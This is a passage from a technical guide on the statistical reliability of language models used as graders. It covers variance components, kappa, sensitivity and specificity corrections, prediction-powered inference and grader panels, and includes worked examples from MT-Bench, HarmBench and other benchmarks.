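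To show that graders are equivalent, a researcher needs to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter. Dubois and colleagues mention a common choice of −0.18 to 0.18 on the log-odds scale. If the whole interval for the difference between graders falls within these limits, the researcher can treat them as equivalent in practice. A difference of 0.18 would raise a 50% chance of reaching a given score to about 54.5%, which may be too much if the leading models are nearly tied. Because units on the hidden scale are hard to interpret, Dubois and colleagues suggest using the fitted model to simulate scores and see how many points an effect changes them by.

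Educational researchers often use a similar model, the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries:

log-odds of the higher of two neighboring scores = quality of the summary − severity of the rater − severity of the criterion − threshold

This version works well for finding unusually strict graders. However, it assigns each grader one severity for all summaries, so finding favoritism towards one system would require another term.

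### Forecasting reliability for other numbers of graders

Once a team knows how large the effects are, it can use generalizability theory to estimate how many graders it needs. The object of measurement is what the scores are meant to distinguish, such as the models on a leaderboard or the essays in an exam. The facets are the conditions that could have varied, such as the graders, the wordings and the repeated runs. The team estimates a variance component for each source of variation, then uses these components to predict the error of designs it has not tried.

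If graders are the only facet and the team averages the scores of *K* graders, the formulas are:

relative error = interaction variance / *K*

absolute error = (grader variance + interaction variance) / *K*

reliability = model variance / (model variance + error)

Relative error matters for rankings, and absolute error matters when comparing scores with a fixed pass mark. Reliability ranges from 0, when error accounts for all the differences in scores, to 1, when there is no error.

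The 25 MT-Bench averages give variance components of 0.435 for models, 0.339 for graders and 0.326 for the interaction between them. The forecasts below are new calculations from those figures.

| Number of graders | Reliability for ranking the five models | Reliability for absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

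Adding a second grader helps most. The interaction figure still includes a little noise from individual questions and answers. A team that has the individual scores should estimate that noise separately. The ranking forecast somewhat understates how stable the models' order is, because it counts any change in the gaps between models as error, even if no models swap places.

With only five models and five graders, the reliability forecasts are very uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.93 for one grader and from 0.51 to 0.98 for five. The forecasts also depend heavily on which graders are included. Removing Qwen from the panel raises single-grader reliability from 0.57 to 0.77, while removing Gemini or Claude lowers it to about 0.43.

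For the top three models, the same calculation gives a model variance of −0.003. A variance cannot be negative, so the usual convention is to set it to zero, which makes the forecast reliability zero for any number of graders. These data cannot separate the three models, though the models may still differ in quality.

### How many prompts, models and runs

Kishore's tutorial extends these forecasts to designs that also vary the prompt and repeat the gradings. The object of measurement is a language learner's written request, and the simulated data contain 120 requests, each scored five times by three models with four prompts. When each request receives *q* prompts, *m* graders and *r* runs, the relative error is:

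relative error = V(request × prompt)/*q* + V(request × grader)/*m* + V(request × prompt × grader)/(*q* × *m*) + V(run)/(*q* × *m* × *r*)

Each V is the variance from one source. Repeated runs reduce only the last term.

| Prompts | Graders | Runs | Grades per request | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
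| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Repeated runs of one configuration agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94. A researcher who checked only this agreement would overestimate how well the scores carry over to other prompts and graders, where the forecast is 0.74. Four grades from two prompts and two graders were also more useful than five from a single configuration. These results depend on the variances Kishore put into the simulation, so a real grader with very noisy scores could benefit more from repeats.

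High reliability doesn't rule out a bias that all the graders share. Kishore made the simulated graders favor longer requests, and the analysis counted part of this bias as a real difference in quality.

The forecast also depends on whether the team wants its conclusions to apply to other graders. If it will always use the same three models, it can treat them as fixed, and the reliability of the design with 12 grades rises from 0.93 to 0.98. The scores haven't changed, but the conclusions now apply only to grades from this panel.

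A grader's measured reliability can depend heavily on whether researchers treat the task as fixed or generalize to other tasks. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, had two people and seven older AI models score the Chinese writing of 30 students. For email tasks, a single AI grader had a reliability of 0.65 when the researchers treated the task as fixed, but 0.29 when they generalized to other email tasks. The figures for a human grader were 0.85 and 0.54.

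Song and colleagues also found that adding a grader can make a score less reliable. On the email tasks, scores from one human and two AI graders were less reliable than scores from one human and one AI grader. The graders were weighted equally, so adding the second AI grader reduced the human's share of the score from a half to a third. The simple forecast for *K* graders doesn't predict this, because it assumes that graders are interchangeable.

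### A forecast for a safety benchmark

Messing applied the same approach to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. Three graders judged 141 answers from four models under five wordings of the grading instructions. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and the interaction between grader and answer for another 16.7%. The wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%, but its interaction with the grader accounted for 12.4%.

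Messing then forecast the standard error for 360 designs. Using three graders and three wordings instead of one of each would reduce the error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with three graders, five wordings and eight repeats, would cost 120 times as much as using one grader and one wording, and reduce the error by only another 5%. For teams that can't afford a large test, Messing recommends estimating the components in a small crossed pilot first.

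The analysis treated each answer as a separate item and did not estimate the interaction between grader and evaluated model. It can therefore show how uncertain the average safety score is, but not whether a different grader would rank the four models differently. A team that wants to compare models needs to estimate that interaction.

### Why internal consistency does not measure the grader

Some reliability statistics need only one grader, one prompt and no correct labels, which makes them an attractive shortcut. A common one is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20. It measures whether answers that satisfy one item on a checklist also tend to satisfy the others:

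KR-20 = *K*/(*K* − 1) × [1 − sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the items / variance of the total scores]

Here *K* is the number of checklist items, and *p* is the share of answers that the grader marks as satisfying an item. The formula has no term for differences between graders because there is only one grader.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Louis Zhu (2026) tested what this coefficient measures. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 210 short science answers against lists of 10 items. Zhu had built the answers from the items, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.5223 for Haiku and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. A perfect grader would have received almost the same value as Haiku, so 0.52 is not evidence of poor grading here. Haiku was wrong on only 4.7% of the items.

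The close match was partly a coincidence. If the same number of errors had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47. Haiku's errors were concentrated in certain questions and answers, which brought the coefficient back up. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the answers were similar in quality to 0.68 when quality varied widely.

The dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy can also be mistaken for measures of a grader's accuracy. Haiku's pass-or-fail decisions were correct for 90% to 96% of the answers, depending on the pass mark. But even a perfect grader scored only 0.54 to 0.68 on the dependability index, which compares squared distances from the pass mark. A perfect grader scored 0.75 to 0.85 on Livingston–Lewis accuracy, because this method treats the checklist as a sample and estimates whether an answer would still pass or fail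 with other items.

Generalizability coefficients also depend on how much the scored answers or models vary. The same five MT-Bench graders had a forecast reliability of 0.87 for all five models and zero for the top three. Louis Zhu therefore criticizes a 2026 paper by Choi and colleagues for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to grade. A team should report the variance components next to any such coefficient, so readers can see whether a low value comes from large errors or from similar models.

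Measuring the grader itself requires either correct labels or a change in the grading conditions. Louis Zhu proposes changing the conditions by scoring the same 210 answers with three wordings of the instructions. In one simulation, the grader always gave an answer the same score under the same wording, so repeated runs would have agreed perfectly. The design still detected the effect of the wording, with an average estimated variance of 0.177 against a true value of 0.175. Individual studies were much less precise, and the middle 90% of their reliability estimates ran from 0.67 to 0.99. Three wordings are therefore probably too few, and Kishore's suggestion of six to ten seems more sensible.

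## Checking a grader against human labels and correcting the score

A crossed experiment shows how much graders differ, but not which is right. To find that out, a team needs answers that people have labeled. The team can use these labels to measure a grader's errors and, under certain conditions, correct the score.

### Why agreement among graders is not accuracy

Agreement among several models would be a good reason to trust their verdict if the models made their mistakes independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether they do, using nine models from seven model families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the most common label among 100 people as the correct one.

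All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If their mistakes were independent, the expected number would be less than one. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs, and only 90.9% of those verdicts were correct.

A standard formula converts the overlap in mistakes into an equivalent number of independent graders:

effective number of graders = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation between errors]

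Here *k* is the number of graders. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones.

People disagreed with each other about many of these sentences, so some of the shared "mistakes" may be reasonable minority readings. But Kohli also found an effective number of 2.0 on a task where the models chose the better of two answers.

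### Drawing the labeled sample

The labeled answers should come from the team's own test, because a grader's accuracy on one task is a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 older models with human annotators on 20 datasets. GPT-4o's agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.84 on one set of instruction-following tasks and below zero on conversations rated for safety. The models also agreed with people less on model-written text than on human-written text. On graded ratings, they agreed less with experts than with non-experts.

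The sample should also include enough answers from each evaluated model to estimate the grader's errors on that model separately. A team comparing five models might label 100 randomly chosen answers from each. The labelers should follow the same rubric as the grader, without seeing the grader's verdicts or the models' names.

Random sampling works poorly when the behavior is rare. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) describes 1,040 responses to adversarial prompts, of which people labeled 48 as successful attacks. A random sample of 100 would contain about five successes, too few to estimate what share of successes the grader misses. Eight graders unanimously rejected 918 of the responses, unanimously accepted 10, and disagreed about the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes.

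A team could therefore label all the disputed responses and a random tenth of the others. It would then have to count each label from the second group ten times. Without these weights, the team would greatly overestimate how successful the attacks were.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) recommends a simpler method for estimating an average score. The method sorts the answers into groups by the grader's score, samples each group in proportion to its size, and averages the human labels for the sampled answers. Sampling some groups more heavily can be more efficient, but it can increase the error if the grader is confident about answers on which human labels vary.

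### Sensitivity, specificity, precision and kappa

Suppose the grader's task is to flag harmful answers. Three measures describe its errors:

sensitivity = harmful answers that the grader flags / all harmful answers

specificity = harmless answers that the grader passes / all harmless answers

precision = harmful answers that the grader flags / all answers that it flags

Many papers call sensitivity "recall". Precision depends on how common harmful answers are, even if the grader's behavior stays the same. With a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.90, precision is 81% if 30% of the answers are harmful, but 34% if only 5% are. Precision measured on one model's answers therefore doesn't apply to a much safer model.

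Raw agreement has a similar problem. If 5% of the answers are harmful, a grader that never flags anything agrees with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the grader and the people would agree if they gave each label as often as they do now, but at random. For the grader that never flags anything, chance agreement is also 95%, so its kappa is zero. Kappa is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether the grader is too strict or too lenient, so correcting a score requires the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

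### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026) reports on about 541,000 judgments from 21 graders. On MT-Bench, every grader's raw agreement with human experts was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than its kappa. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench, another set of answer pairs.

The table below shows five of the graders. Ranks are by kappa.

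| Grader | MT-Bench: agreement, kappa | MT-Bench rank | JudgeBench: agreement, kappa | JudgeBench rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9%, 0.51 | 1 | 96.4%, 0.84 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8%, 0.49 | 2 | 95.6%, 0.88 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5%, 0.49 | 3 | 79.1%, 0.55 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1%, 0.47 | 5 | 66.4%, 0.28 | 20 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8%, 0.43 | 17 | 86.8%, 0.72 | 5 |

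Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap on MT-Bench. The agreement figure excludes pairs that the human experts called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. If three outcomes were equally likely, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, well above the values in the table. Part of the gap seems to come from how the two measures treat ties, so a validation report should state how it handled them.

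The changes in rank also have more than one cause. All 21 graders had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, so small differences decided their order, whereas kappas on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. A second cause is that MT-Bench records experts' preferences, while JudgeBench tests whether the grader can identify the objectively correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B seems to match preferences reasonably well but often fails to spot errors. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the graders' reasoning where they could, so some models might do better in normal use.

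A grader can also be unreliable even when it gives almost the same verdicts on repeated runs. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.99 on MT-Bench, the highest of the graders tested for consistency, but swapping the order of the two answers changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench.

### Four graders and 596 human labels

The direction of a grader's errors matters most when the score is a rate, such as an attack success rate. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four graders with human labels on 596 answers from HarmBench. One was a classifier trained to detect harmful answers, and the other three were small general-purpose models given a short grading prompt.

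People judged about 45% of the answers to be harmful. The precision and sensitivity figures below are Gao's, and the other columns are new calculations from the published results.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Kappa | Reported harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.974 | 0.84 | 0.835 | 0.80 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.648 | 0.87 | 0.810 | 0.53 | 36% |
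| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.174 | 0.99 | 0.940 | 0.18 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.059 | 0.99 | 0.889 | 0.06 | 3% |

Qwen2.5 3B has higher precision than the classifier, but it misses 94% of the harmful answers. Reporting only its precision would make it look like a good grader.

The results don't show that trained classifiers are generally better than prompted models. The three prompted models are small and date from 2024, and Gao did not tune their prompts. HarmBench's developers also created this dataset to validate a classifier, which may give the classifier an advantage.

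Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision. For the classifier this gives 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. But the method only removes false alarms, so for Qwen2.5 3B it lowers the rate from 3.0% to 2.7%, even further from the human figure. Gao acknowledges that the method doesn't fix low sensitivity.

### Correcting a reported rate

A full correction has to remove the false alarms and add back the harmful answers that the grader missed. The reported rate is the sum of two parts:

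reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

Suppose 28.7% of a model's answers are harmful. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 27.8% of all answers correctly and another 7.1% by mistake, so it reports 35%. A second grader, with a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.98, reports 20%. The correction brings the two results back together:

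first grader: (0.35 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.25 / 0.87 = 28.7%

second grader: (0.20 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.65 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.18 / 0.63 = 28.6%

The small remaining difference comes from rounding. Whether each grader's score is too high or too low depends on the true rate. The first grader would overstate any true rate below about 77% and understate any rate above it. The second would switch from overstating to understating at about 5%.

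The formula can also give an impossible rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it with a specificity of 91/94, so the classifier wrongly flags 3.2% of negative cases. If the reported rate is below 3.2%, the formula gives a negative number, which the researchers set to zero.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies any error in the other figures, so a confidence interval should include the uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity as well as in the reported rate. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 graded answers and 200 human labels, intervals calculated this way contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

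Because the correction needs human labels, a team could skip the grader and estimate the rate from the labels alone. Lee and colleagues compared the two options for seven graders on Chatbot Arena, assuming an unlimited supply of model grades. For every grader, human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than the correction. If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal and below about 85%, human labels alone are more precise whatever the true rate. Preferences between chatbots are hard for graders to match. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on only 68% of such comparisons. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough for the correction to help.

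### When error rates differ between models

Measuring a grader's error rates once and using them for every evaluated model saves work, but it is valid only if the rates are the same for all the models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems for which the grader's error rates differ. Both systems gave harmful answers half the time, but the reported rates were 46% for system A and 60% for system B.

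Suppose a team labels only system A's answers and finds that the grader has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84. Correcting both systems' scores with these figures gives 50% for system A, which is right, but 73% for system B. The false gap between the systems grows from 14 points to 23.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro. The test has known answers, so the true difference in accuracy was known. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points with Mistral Large as the grader, and 95% intervals in brackets.

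| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Math | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected grades | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

In biology, the shared correction turned a moderate error into a very large one, with an interval that excluded the true value. A second grader, Gemma 4 31B, gave −21.8 points. Separate error rates removed most of the bias but left an interval too wide to be useful, mainly because Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (*J* = 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's answers).

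Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each evaluated model, along with the difference in *J*. A large difference is a clear warning against correcting the models' scores with shared error rates, but a small one doesn't prove that doing so is safe. In math, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, yet the shared correction still gave a confident result in the wrong direction. The two hypothetical systems have the same *J*, 0.60, although their sensitivities and specificities differ. A team should therefore compare both error rates directly between models.

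### Combining a few human labels with many model grades

The error-rate correction uses human labels only to measure the grader. But if the labeled answers are a random sample of one model's answers, the labels also provide a direct estimate of that model's score. Prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of information:

estimate = average model grade on all the other answers + average of (human label − model grade) on the labeled answers

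Suppose the grader flags 35% of 5,000 unlabeled answers. On 200 other answers from the same model, people flag 28% and the grader flags 34%. The grader's rate is 6 percentage points too high on the labeled answers, so subtracting 6 points from 35% gives a corrected estimate of 29% for the unlabeled answers. The same method works for scores from 1 to 10.

A poor grader can make this estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. A refined version, PPI++, therefore weights the model grades by how closely they follow the human labels, giving them almost no weight if the relationship is weak.

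The table below compares the methods for the two invented graders, assuming a true rate of 28.7%, 200 randomly chosen human labels and unlimited model grades. The figures are new calculations from the published variance formulas.

| Method | Margin of error with first grader | Margin of error with second grader |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.3 points | ±6.3 points |
| Error-rate correction | ±4.3 points | ±6.2 points |
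| PPI++ | ±3.5 points | ±4.4 points |

With the second grader, the error-rate correction gains almost nothing from the model grades, while PPI++ makes the 200 labels about as useful as 400.

The error-rate correction still has the advantage that, as Lee and colleagues show, it remains valid when the labeled set has a different share of harmful answers from the test, as long as the grader's error rates are the same. Prediction-powered inference generally needs new labels for each evaluated model. It also can't fully make up for a very poor grader. In Fiedler's biology comparison, with Mistral Large as the grader, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimated lead of 14.9 points was about three times the true lead.

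Good sampling can provide most of the same benefit. When Liu and colleagues sorted answers into ten groups by grader score and sampled from each group in proportion to its size, also correcting the estimate reduced its mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. They also found that scoring individual models more precisely did not always help identify the best one. Some newer methods use earlier results to choose which answers people label next, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends this approach to rankings.

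### Why a weaker grader can at most double the labels

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (ICLR 2025), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved a limit on how much model grades can help. Their main result covers grades with two possible values, such as safe and unsafe. It applies to any method that gives an unbiased estimate of a model's score from random samples and doesn't model individual prompts.

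The proof has two steps. The first shows that even unlimited model grades cannot multiply the effective number of human labels by more than:

maximum gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the model grades. The second step shows that ρ² is at most one half if the grader agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. The maximum gain is then 1 / (1 − 0.5), or 2, so 200 human labels combined with model grades can give at most the precision of 400 human labels alone.

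Suppose 95 of a model's 100 answers are safe, and the first invented grader, with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.90, checks them. It would find nearly all of the five harmful answers but also wrongly flag nine or ten safe ones. Most of its flags would be false alarms, so they are weak evidence of the true rate of harmful answers. The maximum gain is only 1.4 in this case, compared with 3.1 when 28.7% of the answers were harmful. A grader becomes less useful as the evaluated model gets safer, even if the grader's error rates don't change.

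High agreement doesn't guarantee any gain. A grader that passes every answer would agree with people on 95 of those 100 and add no information.

On MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found gains below a factor of two except when strong models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, the gains were always below two, though sometimes close to it. The limit is most relevant for newly released leading models, which may have no stronger grader and for which labels are hardest to obtain.

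The limit doesn't apply if grading is much easier than the task, for example when the grader has a reliable reference answer. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the corresponding limit is a factor of four. Sampling from groups of similar answers might also help somewhat, but in Dorner and colleagues' tests with leading models, it rarely more than doubled the effective number of labels compared with ordinary stratified sampling.

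### What a team can learn without human labels

Without human labels, a team generally cannot recover the true rate. A reported rate of 35% could come from a perfect grader and a true rate of 35%, or from the first invented grader and a true rate of 28.7%.

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, proved that pass/fail grades are enough to rank models correctly under two assumptions. The grader must be more likely to pass a good answer than a bad one, and its error rates must be the same for every evaluated model. A model with a higher true rate of good answers then always has a higher reported pass rate.

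With three or more levels, these assumptions are no longer sufficient, even with unlimited data. For example, suppose a grader gives the following scores:

| Evaluated model | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Model B | 20% | 60% | 20% |

The grader gives both models an average score of 2. If its only mistake is giving a 2 to one fifth of the answers that deserve a 3, the true averages are 2.10 for model A and 2.05 for model B. If its only mistake is instead giving a 2 to one fifth of the answers that deserve a 1, the true averages are 1.90 for A and 1.95 for B. Both explanations fit the scores exactly, but they imply opposite rankings.

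Vossler and colleagues suggest a Bayesian analysis that repeats the ranking under different assumptions about the grader's errors. This shows how much the ranking depends on those assumptions, but not which of them is true. The assumption of equal error rates is a particular concern because it clearly failed in Fiedler's biology comparison, and a team cannot check it without human labels.

### When the human experts disagree

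All of these corrections treat the human label as correct. Careful people may disagree on questions such as whether an answer is toxic because the rubric is vague or because they have different values. A majority vote hides this disagreement.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) recommend letting raters select every label they consider reasonable. If a rater thinks that both "toxic" and "not toxic" are defensible, a forced choice mainly records how that rater breaks ties. A grader that differs from the rater only in how it breaks ties would then seem inaccurate. The researchers also keep the full distribution of human ratings. When they tested five commercial models as toxicity graders, the one selected using the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one selected using theirs.

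A team should also measure how well human raters agree with each other before setting a target for the grader. On one set of conversations rated for safety, Bavaresco and colleagues found a kappa of only 0.27 between individual raters and the group's combined label. No one could expect a grader to match such labels closely. But GPT-4o's kappa was −0.24, which is worse than chance, so human disagreement alone doesn't explain its poor result.

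When experts disagree about labels, the simplest solution is to calculate the published rate under more than one reading of them. Suppose three experts review 200 answers. All three call 50 harmful, and they disagree about another 20. The harmful rate is 25% if only unanimous cases count and 35% if any expert's objection is enough. The team has to decide which standard fits the purpose of the test or report both rates, because better statistics cannot close that gap. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that expert ratings remain the standard in areas that require such value judgments, including safety and mental health.

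## Choosing graders, keeping them fixed and reporting them

Once a team knows how much its graders differ, it has to decide which to use and what to do when one changes or disappears. Most researchers seem to rely on a single grader. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of multilingual research, reviewed 33 papers that used model graders and classified only one as combining verdicts from several.

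### Four ways to spend the same grading budget

Suppose a team has five graders and can afford five grading calls per question for each evaluated model. Zhu and colleagues compared four ways to use them:

- **One grader:** the model answers each question five times, and the same grader scores every answer.
- **Random grader:** the model answers five times, and each answer goes to a randomly chosen grader.
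- **Full panel:** the model answers once, and all five graders score that answer.
- **Rotation:** the model answers five times, and the graders take turns, so each scores one answer. This is the CyclicJudge method.

The researchers drew 5,000 samples from their MT-Bench data for each method. They compared each sample's ranking with the panel's ranking, which uses every score from all five graders.

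| Method | Kendall's tau with the panel's ranking | Samples with a different top model |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 0.66 | 51% |
| Random grader | 0.92 | 33% |
| Full panel | 0.94 | 27% |
| Rotation | 0.96 | 20% |

Rotation works because the graders' offsets from the panel average cancel out. For the GPT model's answers, the Qwen grader scores 0.81 points below the panel average, Claude 0.23 below and GPT 0.05 below, while Llama scores 0.09 above and Gemini 0.99 above. These offsets add up to zero, apart from rounding, so they cancel out in the model's average if each grader scores a fifth of the answers. Random assignment cancels them only approximately, because one grader may happen to score more answers than another.

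The full panel also cancels the offsets, but it uses all five calls on one answer. That leaves more uncertainty about how the model would answer on another attempt. With *n* questions, *B* calls per question and a panel of *P* graders, the variance from everything except the choice of questions is:

random grader = [σ²(answer) + σ²(grader) + σ²(residual)] / (n × B)

full panel = [P × σ²(answer) + σ²(residual)] / (n × B)

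rotation = [σ²(answer) + σ²(residual)] / (n × B)

Based on the paper's variance estimates for GPT-5.2, the typical error is about 0.58 points with one grader, 0.05 with a random grader or the full panel, and 0.04 with rotation. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using several graders rather than from the choice among these three methods.

Rotation also works with only one call per question. On an 80-question test, each of the five graders scores 16 answers, so the total cost is about the same as with one grader if their prices are similar. The team should shuffle the questions first. Otherwise, if every fifth question is about math, one grader will score all the math. Giving each question to the same grader for every evaluated model also helps, because a grader's unusual severity on that question then affects all the models.

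The comparison includes only grading calls. With five grading calls per question, rotation requires five answers from the evaluated model, while the full panel requires one. For an AI agent that works for hours on each task, the extra answers could cost far more than the grading, which would make the full panel the better choice.

The 20% figure for rotation is partly due to the small gap between the top two models, with Gemini only 0.03 points ahead of GPT. With 50 calls per question, the top model differed from the panel's in 0.2% of samples with rotation and 2.5% with the full panel, but still in about half with one grader. These samples all reuse the same 80 questions, so the 0.2% doesn't show how often the winner would change on new questions. On MindEval, where the top model has a clear lead, all three methods with several graders picked the panel's winner every time with five calls.

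A single grader is reasonable when the gaps between models are large or when a team only wants to track its own model over time. For close rankings or a fixed pass mark, rotating among several graders is a better default. The team should also have all the graders score a small shared sample, because rotation alone doesn't directly measure how much they disagree about the same answer.

Ideally, none of the graders are among the models being ranked. If some are, dropping only each model's grade of itself can make the comparison worse. In the MT-Bench data, this would move Gemini from first place to third, largely because Gemini is the most lenient grader and would still grade every other model.

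### What a panel cannot fix

A panel can average out differences in severity, but it can't correct mistakes its members share. Kohli compared a majority vote of nine graders with the best single grader on three sets of language questions. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7%, while the best single grader's was 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. Giving more weight to accurate graders did not help much. If the graders had made errors at the same rates but independently, the panel would have been about 94% accurate on the first set. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps between actual and independent accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

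Adding graders to a panel also brings diminishing returns. Five of Kohli's graders provided about 90% of the independent information in all nine. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li and colleagues chose a different panel for each answer, and on two tasks agreement with people peaked at about five to eight graders. Choosing panels this way requires training on human labels.

Asking one grader several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang and colleagues took a majority vote over repeated verdicts from Qwen3 1.7B on LLMBar. Accuracy rose from 46.3% with one verdict to 48.2% with five.

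EMERGE, the November 2026 benchmark for emergent misalignment, shows why agreement within a panel can be misleading. Its two graders, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 mini, had an average kappa of 0.80 with each other across the eight behaviors. On the human-labeled test answers, their kappas with the human annotator were only 0.59 and 0.60. This gap is consistent with the two graders making the same errors, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Domingues and colleagues deliberately included many difficult cases in the labeled set, and one person labeled it.

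Averaging also can't settle a disagreement about what to measure. Young's two classifiers used different definitions of faithfulness and gave rates of 97.3% and 53.9% for the sycophancy hints. The average, 75.6%, doesn't measure faithfulness under either definition. The team should choose one definition or publish both rates.

### Combining graders with different scales

Converting every score to a 0–100 scale gives all graders the same endpoints, but one grader's scores may still spread over much more of the scale than another's. In a plain average, the grader with the widest spread has the most influence on the ranking.

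A common solution is to standardize the scores:

standardized score = (score − grader's average) / grader's standard deviation

Standardizing scores gives every grader the same spread, but it can also magnify noise. On MT-Bench, the Qwen grader scores Claude 0.05 points above GPT, and the GPT grader scores GPT 0.76 points above Claude. After standardization across the five models' averages, Qwen's gap counts slightly more than the GPT grader's, so Claude overtakes GPT for second place in the panel's ranking. The 95% intervals around Qwen's two averages are each about ±0.16 points, so its 0.05-point gap could easily be chance. A team should check that a grader can separate the models before giving it equal influence.

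When the question is how much a model changed, it is safer to calculate the change separately for each grader. For each grader and behavior in EMERGE, Domingues and colleagues first calculate the misalignment rate before and after training, then the change as a share of the maximum possible increase:

change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Only then do they average the two graders' results.

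The order of these steps matters because EMERGE turns scores into rates with a cutoff of 30. An answer with scores of 20 and 50 is misaligned according to one grader, but its average of 35 would count as acceptable. The order would not matter if both graders scored every answer and the researchers needed only the difference in average scores.

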